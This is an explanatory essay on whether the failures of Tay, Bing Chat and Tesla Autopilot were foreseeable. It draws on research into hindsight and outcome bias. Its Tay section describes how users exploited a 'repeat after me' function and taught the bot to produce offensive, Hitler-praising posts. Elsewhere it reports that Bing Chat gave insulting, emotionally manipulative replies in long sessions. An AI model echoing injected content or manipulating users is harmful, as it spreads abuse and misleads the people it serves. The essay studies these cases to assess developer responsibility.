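# Were the inputs behind well-known AI failures foreseeable?

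## What does it mean to say a failure was foreseeable?

Companies test artificial intelligence (AI) products before releasing them, but they can try only a small part of the inputs those products will later receive from customers, strangers and traffic. Several well-known products have failed in public on inputs that their makers had not tested, or had not tested enough. Critics then tend to claim that the maker should have foreseen the failure. Whether they are right depends on who knew what beforehand and on what "foreseeable" means.

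On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn habits of speech from the people who wrote to it. Hostile users sent it abuse, and Tay began to post racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages. Microsoft shut it down in less than 24 hours (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, 2017).

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, an assistant built into its search engine. Some users held long personal conversations with it instead of searching, and it produced insults and emotionally manipulative replies. Microsoft linked this behavior to sessions of 15 or more questions in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week.

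Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 driver assistance system, which means that it steers and controls speed but a human driver must supervise at all times. On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck crossed the path of a Tesla with Autopilot on, and the car's driver died in the collision. In *Investigation PE 16-007*, the US road-safety regulator's report, Habib recorded that the emergency braking system gave no warning and did not brake, and that the driver took no action.

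All three are cases of input shift, a difference between the inputs developers tested a system on and the inputs it receives in use. For example, the fitters of an automatic supermarket door, all adults, walk up to it a dozen times, and it opens every time. Then a toddler who is too short for the sensor walks up, and the door stays shut, although no part has broken.

Input shift matters because most claims that a system is safe apply only to particular inputs. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes two standards for AI systems that might seek power against their designers' intentions. A system is "fully PS-aligned" (PS for power-seeking) if it never seeks power in this way on any physically possible input, and "practically PS-aligned" if it never does so on the inputs "it will in fact receive". The practical standard is much easier to meet, but a developer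 who relies on it has to predict which inputs will arrive. Asking whether a failure was foreseeable means asking how good that prediction could have been at the time.

### Imaginable, likely, foreseen, known

In its weakest sense, "foreseeable" means that somebody could have imagined the event, which is true of almost anything. *Black Swans* (2017), the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's guide to risk for the offshore industry, has an example that shows why this is not enough. Until around 1960, specialists accepted that natural gas cannot explode in the open air. Experiments supported this view, but they had used too little gas, and later trials with larger quantities disproved it. Anyone in 1950 could have imagined such an explosion, but the best evidence at the time was against it, so imagining it gave nobody enough reason to plan for it.

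In a more demanding sense, a failure was foreseeable if it was likely enough to plan for, given the harm it would do and the effort needed to prevent it. People can disagree about this even when they had the same event in mind. Risk analysts sometimes list a danger and then rule it out as too improbable. If it then happens, the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association says the analysts foresaw that it could occur but did not think it probable.

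Likelihood also depends on how broadly the event is defined. A major accident somewhere in the oil industry over the next ten years may be quite probable, while each operator still has good reason to believe that its own platform won't have one. Similarly, it would have been safe to predict that some company's chatbot would one day misbehave, but no single company could have learned much about its own product from that prediction.

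Another question is historical: whether someone did foresee the event. Letters, test reports and complaints can settle this, though they cannot settle what was "likely enough". But the person who foresaw the event may have had no say. The Norwegian guide uses the term "unknown knowns" for dangers that some people know about but that are missing from the risk assessment of those in charge. Its test for calling an event unthinkable is to ask "unthinkable for whom".

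Last, the people who decided on release may themselves have known of the danger. They may also not know when others do, as happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. The shuttle's boosters relied on rubber seals called O-rings. On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned how cold the morning would be. One later recalled that the temperature was "way below what we qualified for", which is input shift in a machine with no AI. Thiokol at first advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and the forecast for launch time was about 26. Its management then reversed the advice, though the engineers kept objecting. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the launch decision knew of neither the original advice nor the continuing objections,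 and that with all the facts they would very probably not have launched. The most important thing about the accident is that the engineers foresaw the danger and the officials who decided to launch did not know of it, and simply calling the accident "foreseeable" would hide that.

A failure may also be foreseeable to a developer but not to a user. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* attributed the Williston crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to the car driver's inattention, which it traced to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage for long periods. A driver may not notice this happening, but a manufacturer with many cars on the road is better placed to notice it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues more generally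 that once people know that malfunctions emerge from the way a system is used, those malfunctions become foreseeable for developers, even where they remain unclear to users. This is a claim about what developers ought to know. The related legal idea of notice covers both information about a danger that reached the developer and information that the law holds the developer responsible for having.

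### Kind and detail

An input that causes a failure is foreseeable in kind if the developer could have expected its general class but not its exact form. It is foreseeable in detail if the developer could have expected that input or one almost identical to it.

With Tay, the kind of input was attempts by hostile Twitter users to make the bot say offensive things, and the detail was the particular exploit they found. Scherer (2016) reports in *Tay the Racist Chatbot* that Tay at first repeated users' offensive remarks and before long produced similar ones without being goaded. Developers can expect hostile users and still miss the weakness those users exploit. Microsoft had prepared for some sort of trouble, since it built filters and stress-tested the bot before release. Miller and colleagues could not establish whether its developers knew of the weakness that the attackers used.

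Scherer thought that nobody familiar with social media should have been surprised. That may well be right about the kind of failure. But the article appeared four days after Tay's launch, when the result was already known, so Scherer's confidence is weak evidence of what a careful person would have predicted the day before the launch.

The kind of failure can also be defined so broadly that it includes every failure. Miller and colleagues come close to this when they argue that, even if the developers did not anticipate this particular risk, they should have anticipated that Tay might behave in ways they did not anticipate. That is true of all software that keeps learning after release, so it cannot be used to distinguish a reckless launch from a careful one. It does support taking a precaution that works without knowing what the attack will be. Miller and colleagues propose that people should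 have monitored Tay's output for at least its first 24 hours online.

Yao (2026) faces the same problem in *Acting with AI*, a study of who should pay when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) cause harm. Some legal scholars hold that courts can treat AI failures as foreseeable as a class, even when no one could have foreseen the specific instance. Yao accepts that this helps show that a developer owes some duty of care, but it does not establish how a court should divide the fault between a developer and a user who both contributed to the harm.

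A sensible rule is to describe the kind of event narrowly enough to suggest a precaution the developer could have taken. For example, predicting that people will talk to the system for two hours suggests limiting the length of a conversation, while predicting only that something will go wrong suggests little beyond monitoring.

### Why developers release anyway

When a product fails on an input that was foreseeable in kind, one hypothesis is that nobody at the company expected that kind of input. Microsoft gave this sort of explanation for Bing Chat when it wrote that people were using the assistant for social entertainment, a use "we didn't fully envision". But this is the company's own account, given after the event, and the word "fully" leaves open that it had envisioned much of this use.

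Another hypothesis is that the developer saw the danger, or could have with modest effort, but had too little reason to act because delay was expensive and the harm would mostly fall on others or soon pass. Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who study how organisations make decisions, call one form of this a "predictable surprise". In their definition, as given in MDWiki's *Predictable surprise*, at least some people are aware of the problem, it is getting worse and will probably end in a crisis, yet key decision-makers do not give it priority or respond too slowly to prevent severe damage.

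The remaining hypothesis is that nobody could have listed in advance the inputs, or classes of input, that a system must handle. Scherer points out how hard it would be to program a machine with all the rules of politeness, which depend on the situation, differ between cultures and change over time. Yao makes a similar point about language models: a developer cannot predict which particular falsehood a model will produce in reply to a new input. Both observations are about single instances, so they are a reason not to blame a developer for failing to list every abusive message. They don't show whether the developer could have listed "abusive messages" as a class.

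So even if nobody could have listed the instances, there may still have been a failure of foresight, or of incentive, about the class. The other two hypotheses are harder to tell apart than they look, because what people notice depends partly on what they want to be true. For example, in Harvard Gazette's *Seeing what leaders miss* (2014), Bazerman describes preparing to testify for the US government against the tobacco industry and feeling pressure from the government to weaken his written testimony. He found the request odd, but he was busy and unsure what to make of it, so he did nothing. Six weeks later he read that another expert in the case had reported the same pressure, and only then saw it as possible witness tampering. He asks whether, in such episodes, he failed to notice or noticed and failed to act, and thinks the answer is "often somewhere in the middle".

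People within a company may also differ in what they foresee. Testers may foresee a failure that executives do not, and executives under pressure to ship may have set up reporting so that testers' worries seldom reach them. In that case, the executives lack foresight partly because they lack an incentive to look for problems.

Explanations that can always be "partly true" are hard to refute unless we say what would count against each one. A dated internal warning counts against lack of foresight, at least for whoever read it. Heavy spending on other precautions counts against indifference. Microsoft's filters and stress tests for Tay are evidence of this kind, though not proof. If a simple restriction would have blocked the whole class of inputs, the impossibility of listing them does not explain why the developer left the restriction out.

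### Four tests for a warning

Much of the evidence in these cases consists of precursors, meaning earlier events, complaints or warnings that resemble the later failure. Critics find them easily once they know what to look for. Four questions help to decide how much a supposed precursor proves.

1. Does it date from before the failure, and can anyone show this from a record made at the time?
2. Did it reach the people who decided on release?
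3. How closely did it resemble the failure, in the input that arrived and in what the system then did?
4. Was there a precaution that the developer could have afforded?

The Challenger disaster shows that the four questions can have different answers. In December 1982, NASA classed the O-rings as a part without a backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and in July 1985, after a seal was damaged on an earlier flight, it placed a formal constraint on launches. Both records are early enough to count as warnings. The earlier damage was similar to the later failure but not identical, because the damaged seal was in a nozzle joint and Challenger's booster failed at a field joint. Both joints relied on O-rings, and the field joint was the one that worried Thiokol's engineers the night before the launch. NASA could have waited for warmer weather, and had already called off the launch on January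 27 because of crosswinds. But the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that senior launch officials did not know about the constraint, or that a project manager had waived it for six flights in a row. The public record on chatbots is usually much thinner, and the question of who read a warning is often the hardest of the four to answer.

The drawbacks of a precaution also need careful assessment. After Bing Chat's first week, another post in Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* series announced a cap of 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day. This is a class-level limit, which shuts out a whole class of inputs without listing its members, so Microsoft did not have to know which long conversations would go wrong. The cap's drawbacks seem small, because the company reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 exchanges and that only about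 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages. But the cap also cut off the longer, more sociable chats that Microsoft had just welcomed as a sign of demand, and the company promised to explore raising the limits. Microsoft also had those usage figures only because it had already released the product.

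## How does knowing the outcome distort the judgment?

Anyone who applies these four tests to Tay, Bing Chat or Autopilot today already knows that the product failed, and that knowledge can distort the verdict in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once one knows its outcome. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision, and the people who made it, more harshly because the result was bad. It can affect even a critic who correctly estimates how likely the failure looked beforehand.

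### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff devised the standard way of measuring hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as the war that the British in India began against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814. One group saw four possible outcomes and estimated the probability of each. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. Each of these groups read a different outcome, so three of the four received a false report.

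Among the English-speaking students, those who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. A Gurka victory, which did not happen, got 21.3% from students who did not know the outcome and 38.4% from those who believed the Gurkas had won. In all 24 such comparisons that Fischhoff made across several events, people who had been told an outcome rated it more likely than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

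Students in the second experiment read an outcome and were asked to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In the third experiment, students guessed the answers of other students who had not been told the outcome, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8. The guessing task resembles that of a critic who asks what Microsoft's engineers could have expected. The critic may sincerely try to ignore the outcome and still overestimate what the engineers could have foreseen.

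Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, against 4.28 among students who did not know the outcome. Fischhoff compares this with a remark by Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Fischhoff's later book *Judgment and Decision Making* adds that critics blamed the American naval commander for missing signals that were buried in noise before the attack. A complaint about a chatbot can likewise seem more important once the chatbot is known to have failed.

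Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Early in 1972, before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various results, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. If they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. So an engineer who recalls predicting a failure may sincerely misremember, which is a good reason to insist on a record made at the time.

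The size of the bias is unclear. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect (a correlation of 0.17), which varied with how familiar people were with the task and what they learned about the outcome. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's replication database lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 work. One from 2021, with 890 participants, succeeded and found a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, while attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. Any verdict people reach after a failure is probably somewhat distorted, but there is no standard correction for this.

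### Judging a precaution after the accident

Fischhoff's students estimated probabilities and did not have to say whether anybody had been careless. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested that judgment with 76 Stanford undergraduates. They used a rule that American courts often apply, the Hand formula, named after Judge Learned Hand. It treats a precaution as due if

B < P × L,

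where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause.

In their story, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to pay someone to operate it in winter, when there are no ships. The operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris got caught under it and threatened to cause a flood. Hiring the operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so the city should hire the operator if the chance of a flood exceeds 10% a year.

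The foresight group heard the evidence at a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire someone. The hindsight group heard almost the same evidence at a trial. In their scenario, the city had not hired anyone, a barge and blocks of ice had lodged under the bridge, and the resulting flood had damaged a bakery. A third group heard the trial with a debiasing instruction from the judge to think of all the ways events might have gone differently.

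In the foresight group, 24% (6 of 25) chose to hire the operator. In the hindsight group, 57.7% (15 of 26) held the city responsible for not hiring one. With the debiasing instruction, the share was nearly the same, at 56.0% (14 of 25).

The evidence in all three versions included a memorandum in which the city's disaster commission described this kind of flood and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. The memorandum is a precursor in the sense used here because it was early, reached the right people and named a precaution. Most of those who did not know about the flood still thought the danger was too small to justify the expense, while most who did know thought the city was negligent.

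The groups were small, and a trial, unlike a planning hearing, may invite people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that everyone was told to decide by the probability of a flood, and that the two trial groups also gave higher estimates of that probability. They concede that their trial left out the usual instruction on the burden of proof, which may have made the gap larger than it would be in court.

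Results from students may also not apply to judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, lists hindsight bias among the biases that experimenters have reported in both jurors and professional magistrates, but the evidence on professionals is thinner. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes one of the more direct tests, which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan published in 2016. They gave 84 German judges a criminal case, either with or without its outcome. The judges who knew the outcome considered the harm more foreseeable and therefore found negligence more often.

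The same judges also rated how foreseeable it was that some harm would occur, and knowing the outcome made no significant difference to these ratings. This might mean that hindsight distorts judgments about a kind of event less than judgments about its details. But Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspect that the question was too vague. Judges who knew the outcome probably had the actual harm in mind when they answered, while the others had to guess what the question referred to.

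### Accounts written afterwards

Most people know about AI failures only from accounts written later, so a writer's hindsight bias can spread to readers. Psychologists have studied this by comparing versions of Wikipedia articles from before and after a wide range of events. Most articles showed no trace of hindsight bias, but there was robust evidence of it in articles about disasters. When the researchers had people read biased articles, those who had never heard of the event became biased, and those who were already biased became more so.

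In another experiment, German and Vietnamese participants read the Wikipedia article on the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, either in a version from before the accident or in one from eight weeks after it began. Only the later version discussed causes, and its readers found the disaster more inevitable and more foreseeable. An article about a fatal crash or a chatbot scandal resembles these disaster articles more than the rest of Wikipedia, so it could make the failure seem more foreseeable even if it is neutral in tone and well sourced.

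*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can find biased passages in news, lists signs of hindsight bias. They include stock phrases such as "anyone could have seen this coming" and citing early warnings selectively while ignoring the uncertainty of the time. The benchmark does not count a writer as biased for reporting that analysts were divided and then adding that the critics turned out to be right. A case history therefore has to present the reassuring evidence alongside the warnings.

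People also seem ready to think AI developers could have foreseen harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants invented stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants rated each party's causal role, blame and ability to foresee the harm from 0 to 100. When the user only asked the system to "generate money quickly", participants rated the AI's ability to foresee the harm at 67.9 and the user's at 38.1. In a later study, where the user explicitly ordered the hacking, they rated the user's at 81 and the AI's at 51.9.

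Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to the story. In one version, the company's own tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants blamed the malicious user most but thought the developer was best placed to foresee the harm. In the other version, the user gave only the vague instruction and the company had never run the tests. Participants' ratings of the developer for cause and blame did not differ significantly between the two versions, even though only the first company knew of the danger. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants may have been applying a general expectation that developers should anticipate some form of harm, rather than thinking of this particular hack.

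All of these stories end in harm, so the ratings cannot measure how much knowing the ending inflated them. But the ratings are a reason to be cautious about the popular verdict that a developer "should have known". People may reach that verdict without distinguishing a company that ignored a test result from one that never ran the test, and those two failings need different remedies.

### Outcome bias

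Hindsight bias would disappear if everyone knew exactly how likely the failure had been, but outcome bias might not. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a classic 1988 experiment, this time with 692 people. They read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician decides to go ahead. Half the participants read that the operation succeeded and half that it failed, and everyone then rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

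The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, although the decision and the stated risk were the same. Even among the 44 people who said that the outcome should not count, the averages were 1.71 and 0.96. No group rated the decision without being told an outcome, so the experiment cannot show whether failure lowered the ratings or success raised them. Both may happen with AI products, and a company that skips a test and gets lucky will probably look more competent than it was.

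In practice the two biases are hard to separate, because people who overestimate a risk will also think worse of whoever took it. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń traced the connection in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In the first experiment, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She believes there will be no flood this year and spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children.

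Participants who read the bad ending rated the flood as more probable, the farmer as more negligent and her conduct as more blameworthy. The ending increased blame almost entirely by changing their views of whether she had good reasons for her belief and whether she should have known of the risk. Changed views of the risk and her negligence explained only about a third of the effect on the punishment they thought she deserved, and the rest came from the deaths themselves. So disputes about blame after an AI failure are often really disputes about how likely the failure was, and better evidence can help settle them. People may still demand punishment even when everyone agrees about the likelihood.

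### Warnings that came to nothing

Even a critic free of both biases could go wrong by studying only failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies release 1,000 AI products and 10 of them fail badly. An investigator finds that in 9 of the 10 failures, a user had complained beforehand about similar behavior. This does not show that such complaints are reliable warnings or that the companies were foolish to ignore them, because the investigator has not checked how many of the other 990 products drew similar complaints.

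But suppose users had also complained about 300 of the 990 products that went well. Then 309 products had a complaint, and only 9 of those failed, which is about 3%. The investigator's figure of 90% is the share of failures that had a complaint. A company deciding about a release needs the share of products with a complaint that fail, and nobody can calculate that from the failures alone.

The chance of failure after a complaint depends heavily on how many of the successful products also had one. If only 30 did, the chance rises to 9 in 39, or 23%. A more specific complaint, such as one that quotes the behavior that later caused the scandal, would probably precede fewer of the failures, but it would be much rarer among the successes.

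| Complaint (invented figures) | Among the 10 failures | Among the 990 successes | Chance of failure, given the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and vague | 9 | 300 | 9 in 309, about 3% |
| Equally vague but rarer | 9 | 30 | 9 in 39, about 23% |
| Specific | 6 | 6 | 6 in 12, or 50% |

A complaint that implies only a 3% chance of failure can still be worth investigating. That chance is three times the rate for all releases and about twenty times the rate for products without a complaint, of which 1 in 691 failed. Under the Hand formula, a precaution certain to prevent the failure is worth taking at 3% if the harm from the failure would be more than about 34 times the burden of the precaution. Reading the complaint and trying to reproduce the behavior may easily meet that standard, but cancelling the launch may not. With the specific complaint, the harm would only have to be twice the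 burden.

The number of complaints about successful products is usually unknown, because few people document launches that went well. Journalists and lawyers also search much harder for old complaints after a scandal. If investigators in the example found only 100 of the 300 harmless complaints, they would estimate the chance of failure at 9 in 109, or about 8%, when it was really 3%.

### What reduces the bias

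Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Kamin and Rachlinski report that in earlier experiments, asking people to try harder, rewarding them for unbiased answers and telling them about the bias all failed. One possible reason, according to Palo Alto University's summary of the study of German judges, is that the bias comes from working out why something happened. People doing this give most weight to the facts that fit the outcome, so thinking harder in the same way can make the bias worse.

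Considering how things could have gone otherwise works better, if people actually do it. In the flood experiment, the judge only told participants to imagine other outcomes, which had no effect. In the earlier studies where the method worked, participants had to give reasons for other outcomes or list facts that supported them. Kneer and Skoczeń also found that considering alternatives reduced the distortion somewhat, as did rating the risk before learning the outcome, but neither removed it. Most readers already know about the famous failures, so they can no longer rate the risk first.

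The most effective of the three methods Kneer and Skoczeń tried was to have an expert state how probable the harm had been beforehand, which replaces the reader's guess with a number. This can't remove the bias completely, since participants in Aiyer and colleagues' study knew that the operation carried an 8% risk and the outcome still swayed them. The method also requires a trustworthy estimate. New chatbots seldom have one from before their release, and an expert who makes one afterwards may have the same bias as everyone else.

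Counts of warnings that came to nothing could supply part of that number, but they may not be enough on their own. All three groups in the flood experiment heard something similar when a meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels 14 times in 60 years and had never risen as high as the new bridge. The gap between foresight and hindsight was still more than 30 points. Somebody has to turn the counts into a rate, as in the invented example, before readers can be expected to use them properly.

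Dated records replace memories, which the Nixon study showed to be unreliable, and rule out warnings that people made up or sharpened later. But a reader who knows the outcome still chooses which records to quote, and the flood memorandum shows that two groups can draw opposite conclusions from the same document.

The remaining option is to find judges who do not know what happened, which Kamin and Rachlinski think may be the only way to get rid of the bias entirely. Some legal scholars have proposed splitting trials so that jurors decide on negligence before they learn the outcome, though jurors would probably guess from the trial itself that there had been an accident. According to Palo Alto University, German law seems to rule out such a split, but a court could give an expert witness only the information that the defendant had at the time. It adds that this would not work in a case that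 everyone has heard of. Tay, Bing Chat and the Autopilot deaths are all such cases, and the botmakers who judged Tay and the jurors who found against Tesla knew what had happened.

### When a finding of negligence still stands

Findings of negligence can still be right, partly because people can learn something real from an outcome. In Fischhoff's example, a judge knows of four struggles just like the one between the British and the Gurkas, two of which the Gurkas won. If the judge then hears of another Gurka victory, it is reasonable to raise the estimate above 50%. Nobes et al. (2023) found that people blame whoever caused an accident more when the result is worse, mainly because they infer more negligence, but did not settle whether this is hindsight bias or more rational updating. A first fatal crash should change what engineers believe about the risk, but it is a mistake to assume that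 they could have believed the same thing before the crash.

People may also underestimate dangers that have not yet materialized, which Kamin and Rachlinski call a possible "foresight bias". Their experiment showed that the foresight and hindsight groups disagreed about the flood, but not which group was right, because the true probability of a flood in an invented story is unknown. If developers tend to be too optimistic before a release, some of what looks like harsh hindsight may be a correction of that optimism.

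An exaggerated probability changes the verdict only if the case was close. In the foresight group, the people who decided against an operator put the chance of a flood at 7% a year on average, just under the 10% at which hiring one became worthwhile. Had the operator cost $10,000 instead of $100,000, the threshold would have been 1%, and by their own estimate the city should have hired one. (The 10% figure in their instructions may have raised their estimates, but the estimates would have to be seven times too high to change this.) So if a cheap precaution would have prevented serious harm, a charge of negligence can be justified even after a large correction for hindsight.

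Hindsight bias also has less effect when the dispute is about what people actually knew. Thiokol's engineers objected to launching Challenger in the cold before it was lost, so later readers don't have to estimate what the engineers might have thought. Hindsight can still make their objection look more decisive than it seemed at the time.

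## Should Microsoft have expected the abuse of Tay?

Nobody has published an internal warning about Tay comparable to the Thiokol engineers' objections. The evidence consists of Microsoft's account, the messages Tay posted, and earlier episodes in which strangers got a company's software to say something vile. Several of those episodes are similar enough to Tay's case to be relevant, though one of the most similar became widely known only after Tay had failed.

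### The launch and the attack

Microsoft's research and Bing teams developed Tay for "casual and playful conversation", according to Public Radio Tulsa (2016). Microsoft launched it on March 23, 2016, on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe, and presented it as an experiment in how people and computers converse. That day, one of its developers told BuzzFeed that Tay's replies would become "more appropriate and more relevant" with more conversation (quoted in Reason, 2016).

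Users found two ways to abuse Tay. If someone told it to "repeat after me", it posted whatever that person wrote (CNNMoney, 2016). Tay also picked up language from its conversations and reused it with other people, so a user who had not provoked it could get an abusive reply. An IEEE Spectrum article in the AI Incident Database describes one such user, who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism".

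According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the public still does not know whether Microsoft built the "repeat after me" function or Tay learned the habit from users. The answer affects how much Microsoft is to blame, because a programmer who writes a function that repeats any sentence can immediately foresee that someone will make it repeat slurs, whereas a learned habit might have surprised the bot's makers.

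Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for such pranks, joined in on the first day. Ingram (2016) reported the next morning that Tay had denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent female game developer. Microsoft deleted some of the worst posts and took the bot offline after about 16 hours. By then, Tay had more than 50,000 followers and had sent over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review.

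In its first statement, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". The magazine Reason doubted that there had been much coordination. If Reason is right, the failure was easier to foresee, because an organized campaign is rarer than many users independently deciding to abuse a chatbot.

### What Microsoft had prepared for

On March 25, the Microsoft research executive Peter Lee apologized in the company's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that besides the filters and stress tests, Microsoft had run user studies with diverse groups. It "had prepared for many types of abuses" but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee took responsibility for not seeing this possibility in advance but added that nobody can fully predict misuse without learning from mistakes. CNNMoney reported the apology as an admission that Microsoft could have prevented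 the failure, but Lee in effect admitted only that Microsoft had foreseen abuse in general and missed this particular attack.

Microsoft seems to have anticipated only some of the sensitive topics users might raise with Tay. The bot had prepared answers about Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold, so somebody at Microsoft had expected users to raise race and policing and had decided not to let the bot improvise. But in *Microsoft’s Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, published the day after the launch, Caroline Sinders (2016), a researcher who tested chatbots for a living, reported finding no similar treatment of rape, domestic violence or Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry.

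Tay's filters are harder to assess. Public Radio Tulsa reported that makers of chatbots usually stop them from repeating words such as "Hitler" or "genocide", and that Tay apparently had no such safeguard. Ingram saw no sign of a filter on slurs either. Tay did post about Hitler, but both sources judged from outside, and Microsoft could have installed a filter that missed a lot.

Microsoft may have run the wrong kind of tests. Lee wrote that the stress tests were meant "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience", which is a different aim from finding out how a hostile user could break it. People who agree to take part in a company's study also have little reason to sabotage its product, even if they come from diverse backgrounds. Microsoft has not published the tests, so a tester may have tried to attack Tay and missed the weakness that users later exploited.

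### Why XiaoIce was a poor guide

Microsoft had another reason for confidence. It had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014, and by Lee's account some 40 million people were using it. Lee cited it in the apology as the success that had led to Tay, and Motherboard noted that XiaoIce had never experienced the kind of abuse that hit Tay. In early 2016, this was real evidence that a chatbot like Tay could reach tens of millions of people without a comparable scandal.

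But a very large sample from one population can be a poor guide to another. A pollster who interviewed 40 million people in China would still not know how Americans were going to vote. Lee called the United States a "radically different cultural environment" and described Tay as a first attempt to find out whether such a bot would appeal to people there. So Microsoft knew it was changing the inputs. It seems to have thought more about whether Americans would like the bot than about whether they would attack it.

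People also used XiaoIce differently from Tay. Santa Clara University quotes a New York Times report that users often turned to XiaoIce when they had a broken heart or had lost a job, and often told it "I love you". They were confiding in a bot on their phones, without an audience, whereas anyone who got Tay to praise Hitler on Twitter could show the result to the world, which was most of the appeal.

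XiaoIce's team had installed measures to screen out objectionable material and had considered taboos in Chinese etiquette, according to Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide*. State censorship of the Chinese internet may also have deterred some provocation, though nobody has measured that effect. XiaoIce's good record was therefore partly due to its safeguards. That record supported releasing an American bot with equally thorough safeguards, designed to cover American taboos.

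The technology does not explain why XiaoIce succeeded and Tay failed. Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Likable Chatbot* (2021) asked why the same techniques had won XiaoIce millions of monthly users but led Microsoft to discontinue Tay, and reported research on the personalities people prefer in a chatbot. If the users and the bot's persona mattered that much, Microsoft's years of running XiaoIce had tested the technology, which was the part of the system least likely to fail.

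### Earlier hijackings

The nearest public precedent for "repeat after me" was Coca-Cola's #MakeItHappy campaign in February 2015. It invited people to reply to hateful tweets with the hashtag, and an automated system rearranged the text into a cute picture, which Coca-Cola's account posted. Most people used it for trolling, according to Mediaite's *Coke Ends #MakeItHappy Campaign After Gawker’s Hitler Trolling*. A staff member at the news site Gawker got the account to post a white nationalist slogan in the shape of a balloon dog. Gawker then built a bot that fed the system *Mein Kampf* line by line, and Coca-Cola's account reposted several passages. This went on for several hours before the company's staff noticed, according to The Drum's *Coca-Cola scraps #MakeItHappy Twitter promo following Gawker hijack* (2015).

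Coca-Cola's system posted on the same platform as Tay, and there too a hostile stranger chose the words and an automatic system published them under a famous company's name. But Coca-Cola's system did not learn from users, so every bad post needed a new provocation. Microsoft could not have foreseen replies like the one about Ricky Gervais from this episode.

Three months earlier, the New England Patriots, an American football team, had thanked fans on Twitter with automatically generated pictures of a jersey bearing each fan's username. One username was a racist slur. The team said a filtering system had failed, according to Associated Press' *New England Patriots apologize for offensive tweet* (2014). Two trade and news sites immediately drew a general lesson. MarTech's *Patriots’ #1MillionPatriots Twitter Celebration Interrupted By A Racist Troll* opened with "Beware social media robots",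 and Talking Points Memo's *New England Patriots Apologize For Sending Out N-Word In Twitter Promo* advised brands not to trust a filter to protect their accounts. Both warnings were published before anyone could have had Tay in mind.

An online poll in 2012 shows who might try to abuse a public chatbot like Tay. A Mountain Dew promotion asked the public to name a drink, and "Hitler did nothing wrong" was among the top-ranked names. TIME's *Mountain Dew’s ‘Dub the Dew’ Online Poll Goes Horribly Wrong* named 4chan as the likely culprit and acknowledged that the same board had manipulated the magazine's own poll in 2009. The Mountain Dew poll didn't involve a bot, but 4chan was also suspected in the abuse of Tay in 2016, and Hitler was again a subject.

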